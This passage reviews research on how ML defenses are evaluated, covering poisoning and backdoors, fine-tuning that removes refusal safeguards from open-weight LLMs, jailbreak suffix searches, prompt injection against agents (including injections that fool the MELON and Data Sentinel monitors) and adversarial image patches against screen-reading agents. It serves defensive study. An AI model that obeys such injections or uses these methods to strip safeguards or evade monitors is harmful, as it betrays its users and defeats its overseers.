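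The gradient-matching experiments used ten random targets, with eight newly initialized victims for each. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time when neither side used augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and rose to 91.25% when the attacker also accounted for it. With only ten targets these figures are rough, and the 32.5% has a standard error of 12 percentage points, but the drop and the recovery are far larger than that. Under the same procedure and augmentation, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 90% for gradient matching. Augmenting the poisons was therefore not enough to make an attack work when its objective assumed fixed features.

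The success of poisoning still depended on the victim's architecture. On the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against that design, 36% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Using six networks, two of each design, raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, but that attacker knew which three designs the victim might use. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data without revealing its design, the attacker's label ranked first in one of five runs and in the top five in every run.

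Witches' Brew also worked on ImageNet, where poisoning 0.05% of the training pictures was enough 80% of the time to fool a newly trained ResNet-18. Poisoning that many is harder than it sounds, because all the poisons come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 0.05% of the dataset is about half of an average class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results, so an attacker who controls one website would fall well short of half a class.

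### Triggers in one place

Backdoor attacks had a simpler form of the same fault. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) observed that most existing work kept the trigger's position and appearance the same in the training and test pictures. The researchers trained two CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets, the original backdoor attack. A quarter of the training pictures carried a 3 × 3 pixel square in one corner and the label "deer".

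The attack succeeded on every test picture when the square was in its usual place. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the success rate to below 50%. Darkening its gray pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while lightening them had no effect.

Li and colleagues first used this as a defense. Flipping each picture left to right before classifying it reduced the success rate of BadNets to about 1% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Another version shrank the picture by four pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of the original size, which reduced the success rate to under 2%. The flip had no effect on a third attack, whose trigger was symmetrical.

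They then trained new backdoors on poisoned pictures that they had randomly flipped and shrunk. BadNets' success rate returned to 100% against both defenses, which had worked only because the attacker had not expected them. The change made the attack with the symmetrical trigger less effective on one network, where its success rate against an undefended model fell from 96% to 86%.

These tests used the same transformations that the new backdoors were trained with, so they do not show how far the robustness extends. The researchers also printed some pictures and photographed them from near and far. In every photo they present, the new backdoor produced the label "deer" and the standard one did not, but they give no success rate for the photo test. All the attacks assume an attacker who can tamper with a large share of the training set.

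### Safeguards for open-weight language models

When a company releases a language model's weights (its parameters), anyone can fine-tune the model. Most released models have been trained to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Because the attacker does the fine-tuning, a developer testing such a safeguard has to guess how the attacker will train the model.

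In *Representation Noising* (2024), Domenic Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful answers toward random noise. This should leave little harmful information for later training to recover. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), which removes knowledge about weapons in a similar way, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They tested TAR against 28 "adversaries" and called it the first method to prove robust in an evaluation of that kind.

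Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the developers' released model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code had kept the order fixed, so every run came out the same. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

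At two of the three learning rates (the size of each training step), in the worst of the five runs, the model with RepNoise was almost as harmful as the same model without the safeguard. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, and the original code reproduced them with shuffling switched off, so they were correct for one ordering of the data.

The team tested TAR on multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, where random guessing scores about 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two fine-tuning attacks left the model's score at that level and a third raised it to about 45%. When the team ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

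The average run matters when a well-meaning user fine-tunes once, because they will get a typical result, but the worst run matters when an attacker can train repeatedly and keep the run that worked.

Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training programs with a widely used public one, the attacks became more consistent, and RepNoise did no better than no safeguard. A different learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR succeed reliably. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR had mainly made the first steps of training unstable. If so, it resembles the image defenses that masked their gradients, because it obstructed a particular search without removing the knowledge. Training on biology text outside the knowledge TAR was meant to remove also brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, which supports this explanation.

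Changing the question format was enough to get past an earlier version of TAR, without any fine-tuning. The model scored near 25% when researchers checked only which answer letter it ranked highest, but above 45% when they put the questions in its normal chat format and read its written answers. The next version corrected this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Many of the 28 adversaries were similar. In the biology test, 20 of them fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank adaptation, a common method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added parameters, and TAR's developers had themselves found that this method largely broke the safeguard. These two successes barely change an average over all 28 adversaries. Carlini had made the same objection to DEEPSEC's averages over attacks on image classifiers.

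Rosati and colleagues had disclosed the sensitivity to seeds in an appendix. At the same learning rate, RepNoise withstood three passes through the harmful data with the seed set to 17 but failed after one pass with the seed set to 7. They called this a limitation and said it was why they had not reported averages over seeds in the main paper.

Which of two safeguards looks better can also depend on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with BECON, using one seed in its main tables and three in an appendix. In one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness score was 9.6 with the first seed, far better than BECON's 34.3. With the other two seeds, RepNoise scored 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON stayed at about 33, so the three-seed averages are nearly equal. In a second attack, RepNoise also won with the first seed, but BECON had the better average, 25.6 to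 32.3. The paper repeated only these two comparisons, both of which RepNoise had won, so it doesn't show whether any of BECON's wins would also reverse with other seeds.

Attackers can also train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six safeguards on four open-weight models at three learning rates, continuing the same attack for three passes through the data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one safeguard kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker.

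Qi and colleagues say such safeguards may still be useful, since they may make attacks harder or stop an ordinary user from removing the protection by accident. They recommend narrower claims, like a burglary rating which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard could similarly be rated to withstand a stated amount of training with stated methods. To earn that rating, the developer would have to search for the worst result across all training within those limits.

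### Privacy defenses

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that privacy defenses, too, had been tested with weak attacks and scored on averages. These defenses are meant to stop an attacker from learning whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The usual test measures the share of training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of records that were not used in training. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, that share was 4%. The researchers used 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data to measure the risk to each picture separately, and for the most exposed picture the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. They re-tested five defenses with attacks adapted to each one, and scored them on planted pictures that stood in for the most exposed records, such as pictures with wrong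 labels. The defenses leaked about ten times as much as the standard test had indicated, and their ranking changed completely. None matched a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, an established method that adds noise during training, at similar accuracy. To reach that accuracy, the researchers had to reduce the noise so far that DP-SGD's mathematical privacy guarantee became meaningless, so the evidence for its advantage also depends on the attacks they tried.

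## Language-model defenses tested on stored prompts, 2023–2025

By 2020, nearly all developers of image-classifier defenses were trying adaptive attacks, though often weak ones. Developers of language-model defenses mostly went back to fixed tests, partly because text is harder to attack automatically than images. According to Nasr and colleagues, these developers usually tested with a stored list of harmful prompts, or with an automatic attack that used little compute and was not adapted to the defense.

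### Attacking text

PGD can change a pixel by any amount, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Llama 2's list has 32,001 tokens, so an attacker adding 25 tokens to a prompt has more than 10¹¹² combinations to choose from. The attacker cannot search them by taking small steps along the gradient, because no token lies one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) concluded for this reason that gradient descent was unlikely to work on text.

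*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced a workaround that many later papers reused, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attacker adds a string of tokens to a request and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient as though each token could change gradually.
2. Use it to list replacement tokens that look promising.
3. Run the model on the candidates and keep the one that most raises the probability of a chosen opening, such as "Sure".

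The GCG attack tries to make a model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that does so usually goes on to comply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) called the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock", but GCG did not overcome it completely. GCG uses gradients to suggest token replacements, and many of these are poor because a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes, while replacing a token is a large one.

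Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, a language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. Against an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%, even though GCG had access to the model's parameters. They attributed GCG's lower success rate to unstable optimization when run with a reasonable amount of computation. A failed GCG attack is therefore little evidence that a new defense works, just as a failed PGD attack was little evidence when a defense masked its gradients.

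### Jailbreaks adapted to each model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to produce. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, state the attacker's problem for a harmful request R as:

find a prompt P such that JUDGE( model(P), R ) = yes

The attack combined a handwritten prompt template, adjusted for some models, with a 25-token suffix. A random search changed a few neighboring tokens of the suffix at a time and kept each change that made the desired opening of the model's answer more probable. This search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. For difficult requests, the search started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. Claude models do not reveal probabilities, so the attack on them mostly used a feature that lets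 the user write the beginning of the model's answer.

"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10. Attacks adapted to each model reached 100% success on almost every model tested. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, a prompt template alone scored 0%, adding a random search for a suffix raised that to 50%, and starting the search from a better suffix raised it to 100%. On GPT-4o, without any search, the standard template scored 0% and one rewritten for that model scored 72%.

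Andriushchenko and colleagues' most telling case was R2D2, a model adversarially trained against GCG. In an earlier test on a different set of requests, GCG had succeeded against it only 6% of the time. R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts structured like GCG's, with a request followed by a suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual method, which uses the same structure, succeeded only 12% of the time. They then switched to a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate, which succeeded 90% of the time, or 100% when combined with random search.

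Andriushchenko and colleagues warned that testing with even a large suite of static attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. None of their own attack methods worked on every model.

### AgentDojo and its built-in injections

Many developers of defenses for agents used the same test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an incoming email or on a web page. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

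AgentDojo comes with a template called "Important message", which tells the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. On GPT-4o, the template succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it used the correct names for the model and the user, but in only about 23% when either name was wrong. Adapting the attack further, by choosing the best of four templates for each case, added another 10 percentage points.

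Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks" and expected others to add adaptive ones. They tested prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. They called it a reasonable defense against their own attack but doubted it would work against an adaptive one. Several developers nevertheless presented good scores against the built-in attacks as evidence that their defenses worked. *AutoDojo* and other 2026 benchmarks addressed the lack of adaptive attacks.

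### Eight agent defenses

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which the agent reads one planted text and then takes one or two steps. Their agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. Without a defense, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. With optimized strings adapted to each defense, every success rate was above 50%.

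One defense, a classifier trained to spot injections, flagged 61% of the plain ones. The researchers then optimized their strings both to control the agent and to make the classifier output "harmless". Detection fell to 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. Another defense rejected text with high perplexity, to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, which look like gibberish. When the researchers switched to a method that produces more readable strings, the filter caught 1% of them.

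These attackers could read the parameters of both the agent and the defense, which nobody outside the developer can do with a commercial system. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone and noted that a combination might be stronger. The baseline rates of 56% and 9% come from plain injections, so the higher rates under adaptive attack are not evidence that the defenses made agents less safe.

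### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The most extensive re-test is Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its fourteen contributors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had both worked on the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses. They chose twelve defenses of four kinds:

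- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions, and the group also tested prompt sandwiching and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO).
- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The three were Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target injections.
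- Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. The four were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Hidden checks rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. The two were Data Sentinel and MELON.

In all the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes the next ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also follows this loop, but the group needed four versions of the loop for text.

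The gradient version is GCG, which the group used only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model without safety training gets five tries per session, sees the output and a score after each one, and runs 32 sessions for each case. Training then makes its more successful proposals more likely. The attacker model also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

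The search version keeps a pool of past attempts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write better ones, eight at a time. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no result would not show progress before the first success. When the defense is a filter, the attacker also sees its verdict and confidence. The group allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, leaving out the banking tasks as less realistic. In the fourth version of the loop, the attackers are people in an online contest.

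### Results by type of defense

The table gives results for defenses added to two commercial models. The "stored attack" is AgentDojo's built-in template. On GPT-5 Mini, it scored 0% in every row.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stored attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
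| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The stored template failed every time against the undefended GPT-5 Mini, so even a defense that did nothing would have earned a perfect score. The search attack broke the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

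Stored injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The search attack raised the success rate against both defenses to 95% or more on every model except GPT-5 Mini. The 1% rate came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone allowed only 5% of stored attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the stored template.

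MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore template injections. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every StruQ case that Nasr and colleagues tested, often by imitating system-level instructions, and had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers. They compare these defenses to image networks trained on weak or precomputed perturbations.

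PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, at 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, so much of the filter's apparent strength may come from blocking harmless text. Many of the injections that got past the filters resembled routine office notes, which a filter could hardly flag without raising more false alarms.

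MELON runs the agent twice, once on the user's request and once on a harmless request to summarize the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the planted text probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack used no information about MELON and still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the run on the user's request. When the attacker knew MELON's design, it soon wrote injections that told the agent to behave normally if it was summarizing, and these succeeded 95% of the time.

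Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text. One attack evaded this check by redefining the task instead of openly overriding it. In one example, the user wanted the model to judge the sentiment of a text and the attacker wanted it to detect spam. The planted text made spam detection the main task and presented the sentiment as a clue to whether the text was spam. On both tasks tested, the model did what the attacker wanted with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defense.

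### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 AgentDojo challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know whether a defense was in place. For each challenge, at least one participant succeeded. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both had tried. The participants together succeeded in 100% of them, and the search succeeded in 69%.

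This compares hundreds of people with a single run of an automated search. Each participant was in effect a fresh start, but the search was never restarted, although its results varied a lot from run to run. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows that a crowd finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but not that a typical expert would beat the search.

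Success per submission is an even worse guide. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded short prompts, so people who had already won kept submitting trimmed versions. The mix of beginners and experts could also differ between challenges.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts had higher success rates than manual ones on most of the challenges it examined, though people sometimes did better where a challenge needed a creative idea. This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one above, because a crowd with a low average success rate can still contain one person who succeeds.

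Another option is to pay a few professional attackers. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a defense paper, seven experts worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000, the same amount as the contest's prizes. They submitted 2,894 injection strategies, and 386 worked against at least one model.

### Errors by automatic graders

An attacker that optimizes a score may raise it without achieving the goal. In one StruQ experiment, the attacker could choose both the phrase it wanted the model to produce and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue a repetition, but this did not test the defense. Nasr and colleagues also warn that adversarial examples can fool the classifiers researchers use to judge harmful answers.

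*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with people on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the answers that people considered harmful, and people agreed with 83.5% of its flags. For every 100 harmful answers, it flagged about 117, including 19 false alarms. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, and the one that caught the fewest would have flagged only six or seven answers for every 100 harmful ones. The choice of judge could therefore change a reported success rate more than tenfold on the same answers. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time.

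False positives matter more when an attacker tries repeatedly and stops at the first apparent success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that generating many candidates can accumulate false positives. For example, if a judge mislabeled 1% of refusals as successful attacks, 100 independent refusals would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed up to 100 restarts to reach a 100% attack success rate on Claude 2.1, and they marked that result because GPT-4, the judge, had produced several false positives.

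Eight of the twelve defenses in the Nasr study are less exposed to this problem because AgentDojo uses programs to check what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge partly because a successful injection might also take over the judge. But coded checks make mistakes too, and the contest's organizers had people review appeals. The results for Circuit Breakers and RPO deserve more caution because the attacker's score in those tests included a harm classifier's output.

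### A stronger attacker than most

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, detailed feedback and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defense. Few criminals would have all of this, but the group argues that a claim of security has to hold even against such an attacker. They say evaluators should "try as hard as possible to break the defense" and call it secure only if they fail.

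Contest participants succeeded without knowledge of the defense, and so did the search attack in most MELON scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defense, although a powerful model wrote each attempt.

The more serious objection, which Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) raise in *Learning to Inject*, is that the search attack assumes the attacker sees the victim's full output, whereas someone who plants text in an email may see none of it. Such an attacker could practice on another system first, but Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The attacker would probably have to practice on the same commercial model, which anyone can rent, but would still lack access to a company's private filter. The objection hardly applies to jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and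 reads every answer.

Attack results against MetaSecAlign depend heavily on the choice of attacker. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to write injections, using mainly the outcome of each attempt as feedback. *PISmith* (2026) also trained an attacker model and tested it on the 8B version of the defense. In *Claudini*, AI agents designed white-box attacks, but their goal was easier because the model only had to output one fixed word.

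| Attack | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's static attacks | 70B model, agent tasks | 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 70B model, agent tasks | 22% |
| Nasr and colleagues, search | 70B model, 80 agent scenarios | 96% |
| Best earlier method in *Claudini* | 70B model, one fixed word | 82% |
| Best AI-designed methods in *Claudini* | 70B model, one fixed word | 100% |
| Three search methods, including TAP | 8B model, average of 13 benchmarks | 11–21% |
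| *PISmith*, one try | 8B model, average of 13 benchmarks | 87% |

The rows differ in task and access, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. But a developer who had tried only TAP and similar searches on the 8B model could have reported an "adaptive" success rate of about 20%, which would have been far too low. Outsiders will also find the 96% hard to check. Nasr and colleagues did not release their search code, so Chen and colleagues had to write their own version for comparison.

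Nasr and colleagues say their figures are not a ranking of the defenses. They also conclude that the prompting defenses made agents no more robust than having no defense. That is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without reducing the agent's performance when it was not under attack. They expect a larger attack budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

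The twelve defenses also leave out an important design, in which the agent plans all its actions before reading any outside text so that an injection cannot add new ones. The group skipped this design because its attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that the design suits only some tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues had tested a simple, related defense, in which the agent chooses its tools before reading anything untrusted, and it cut the stored attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack.

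## Attacks on screen-reading agents when the page changes, 2024–2026

Some agents operate a computer based on what appears on its screen, so an attacker can target them with an image. On a shopping site, for example, an agent sees product photos that strangers have uploaded. An attacker who uploads one does not control where it appears on the page or what surrounds it.

### From screenshot to click

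Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, describe a typical agent of this kind, which repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. A program called a screen parser finds the buttons, text and images, draws a numbered box around each one, and lists them with short descriptions.
3. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, receives the user's request, the list, a record of earlier steps and the marked-up screenshot. It writes a reply containing its reasoning and a command.
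4. Other software extracts the command from the reply and carries it out as clicks or keystrokes.

Some agents have no parser, and the model gives screen coordinates instead of a box number.

An attacker can put words on the screen for the model to read and obey, or alter the pixels of an ordinary-looking image until the model writes a command the attacker chose. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works much better on images than on text because pixels can change by small amounts.

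### Pop-ups that matched the page

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, attacked agents with visible text. Their software drew a clickable box on the screenshot wherever it found enough space. The box contained a summary of the user's request in capitals, an instruction to click at the box's coordinates, and an "OK" button. They tested five commercial models on easy tasks from two standard test environments, OSWorld for desktop programs and VisualWebArena for websites. On average, the agents clicked the box in 86% of the steps in which it appeared.

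The boxes moved from step to step, but the software processed each screenshot before writing the text, so the coordinates were always right and the summary always matched the request. An advertiser who buys space on a page would not know the coordinates or the request.

Zhang and colleagues also removed this knowledge piece by piece. With GPT-4-Turbo working from plain screenshots, replacing the coordinates with "click here" cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 11.3%, about the same as giving random coordinates. The rate was still 72.8% when the agent's screenshots had numbered boxes, because the agent could read the pop-up's number. When the attacker had to guess the user's request from the contents of the screen, the attack succeeded 53.9% of the time with plain screenshots, but only 8% of the time against a GPT-4o agent on websites. Halving the size of the pop-up barely changed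 the success rate.

The researchers concluded that attackers have relatively little need to know the position. That holds only for agents with numbered boxes. GPT-4-Turbo failed partly because it was bad at locating things on a screen, so the 11.3% may also understate the risk from newer agents.

The pop-up tests measured clicks per step, which can make an attack look weaker than it is over a whole task. In one test of a defense against slightly reworded pop-ups, the agent clicked on a pop-up in 10.4% of steps but did so at least once in 44% of tasks.

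### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues hid the attack in the pixels of an image they called a malicious image patch. They placed the patch either in the middle of a desktop wallpaper or in a post on the social network Bluesky. It covered about one-seventh of the screen, and they could change each color value by at most 25/255.

The goal was to make the model write an exact program. One program, 33 tokens long, fills the computer's memory with junk, and the other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website. If the program consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the attacker adjusts the patch to minimize

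−Σⱼ log P( yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, the agent's text input, the screenshot with the patch )

The search stopped when every token had a probability above 99%. In the first experiment, the team tuned each patch on one screenshot and one task. In the second, they tuned each patch on every combination of 12 screenshots and 12 tasks, drawing eight combinations at random for each step. This method applies expectation over transformation to screens.

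The table gives success rates for an agent running on an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The ranges cover both locations and both programs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Patch tuned on | Tested on | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screenshot, one task | The same pair | 100% | 100% |
| One screenshot, one task | The same screenshot, new tasks | 57–100% | 31–66% |
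| One screenshot, one task | New screenshots, the same task | 0% | 0% |
| 12 screenshots, 12 tasks | New screenshots and new tasks | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 screenshots, 12 tasks | New screenshots and tasks, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

The first and third rows are the clearest example in this field of how a fixed environment can hide an attack's weakness. With the same patch, model and task, rearranging the icons or posts made an attack that had always succeeded fail every time. Varying the screenshots during tuning solved the problem but took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for the single-screenshot patches.

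Sampling lowers the rates because every token must be correct. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, a 33-token program appears in full about 72% of the time (0.99³³), and a 52-token program about 59% of the time. Greedy decoding produces the program every time as long as each token is the most probable one. The decoding setting, which the user or developer chooses, can therefore change how dangerous the same patch appears in tests.

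The general patches still had a fixed position on the screen. Icons moved around the wallpaper but never covered the patch, and the posts in the feed changed but the patch was always in the first one. A fixed position is reasonable for a wallpaper if the attacker knows the shape of the screen and no window covers the patch, but much less so for a feed, whose order depends on who is reading and when.

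Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, tested the effect of position alone. They tuned a patch for one spot on a web page, then tried it 12 times there and 12 times at each of eight surrounding spots. The model wrote the attacker's text in 11 of the 12 trials at the original spot and in none of the 96 trials elsewhere. Because they tuned the patch at only one position, the result does not show that a patch tuned for several positions would fail.

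Aichberger and colleagues found other limits in their own tests. When an agent had first opened a browser and navigated to the social network itself, the patches succeeded on new screenshots 42% or 67% of the time with greedy decoding, depending on the program. The team also tuned a single patch for about 74,000 steps until it worked on three Llama 3.2 models, but it never worked on a fourth model from the same series that they had left out of the tuning.

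### Chameleon and the simulated pages

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group, also let the position change in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. Their study, presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2026, opens with two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same product photo appears in a different place each time, among different products and banners. In their threat model, the attacker is an ordinary user who can upload an image but cannot predict its position, its neighbors or the victim's request. However, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters, which is realistic only for agents built on open models.

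The Chameleon attack trains the image on artificial pages. The researchers had GPT-4o turn a real page into a template that kept the site's layout and style but had empty slots for content. They collected an average of more than 5,000 real items per site, with pictures, titles and prices. At each training step, a program fills the template with random items, puts the attacker's image among them and takes a screenshot. Another model then writes a request that a user might make on that page.

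Training on varied pages was not enough for the best results, because other pictures on the page competed with the attacker's. Chameleon therefore also uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The search minimizes

loss on the target command + 0.3 × ( average attention outside the image / average attention inside it )

If the average weight inside the image is twice the average outside, the ratio is 0.5. Lowering the ratio further gives the attacker's image more influence, wherever it is on the page.

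The target command was an instruction to open a particular web address. Zhang and colleagues tested on 1,200 new pages for each of six simulated sites: Amazon, Taobao, RedNote, Bilibili, NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music. They compared Chameleon with patches tuned without any page around them and with their own re-implementation of the 2025 malicious image patches, tuned on 12 handmade screenshots per image. The table shows average success rates over the six sites. The last two columns come from an ablation on two of the models, in which the researchers removed one part of Chameleon at a time.

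| Model | No page context | 2025 method | Chameleon | Chameleon, no simulator | Chameleon, no attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% | – | – |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% | 16.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% | 34.0% | 42.6% |

These averages combine sites with very different results. Chameleon succeeded 77% of the time against LLaVA on NetEase Cloud Music and 8% of the time against UI-TARS on QQ Music. The strict scoring counted an extra space or a "www" in the address as a failure.

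### How fair the comparison was

Chameleon's training and test pages came from the same generator, so the attackers had in effect chosen the distribution of environments on which the attack was scored. The test used new pictures and requests but kept the training template. A real site also changes its banners, column widths and design, and none of the six test sets measures how well Chameleon would work on a layout that was not in its training data.

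The 6–11% for the older method comes from re-implemented patches rather than a re-test of the originals. Aichberger and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2 models, none of which is among the four models here. Their patches filled one-seventh of the screen, while a product thumbnail is usually far smaller. They also ran at least 20,000 steps to get a patch that worked on new screens. Zhang and colleagues list a single budget of 5,000 steps, with a looser limit of 32/255 per color value. If the re-implemented patches also got 5,000 steps, the search may have stopped too early to find ones that worked on new screens.

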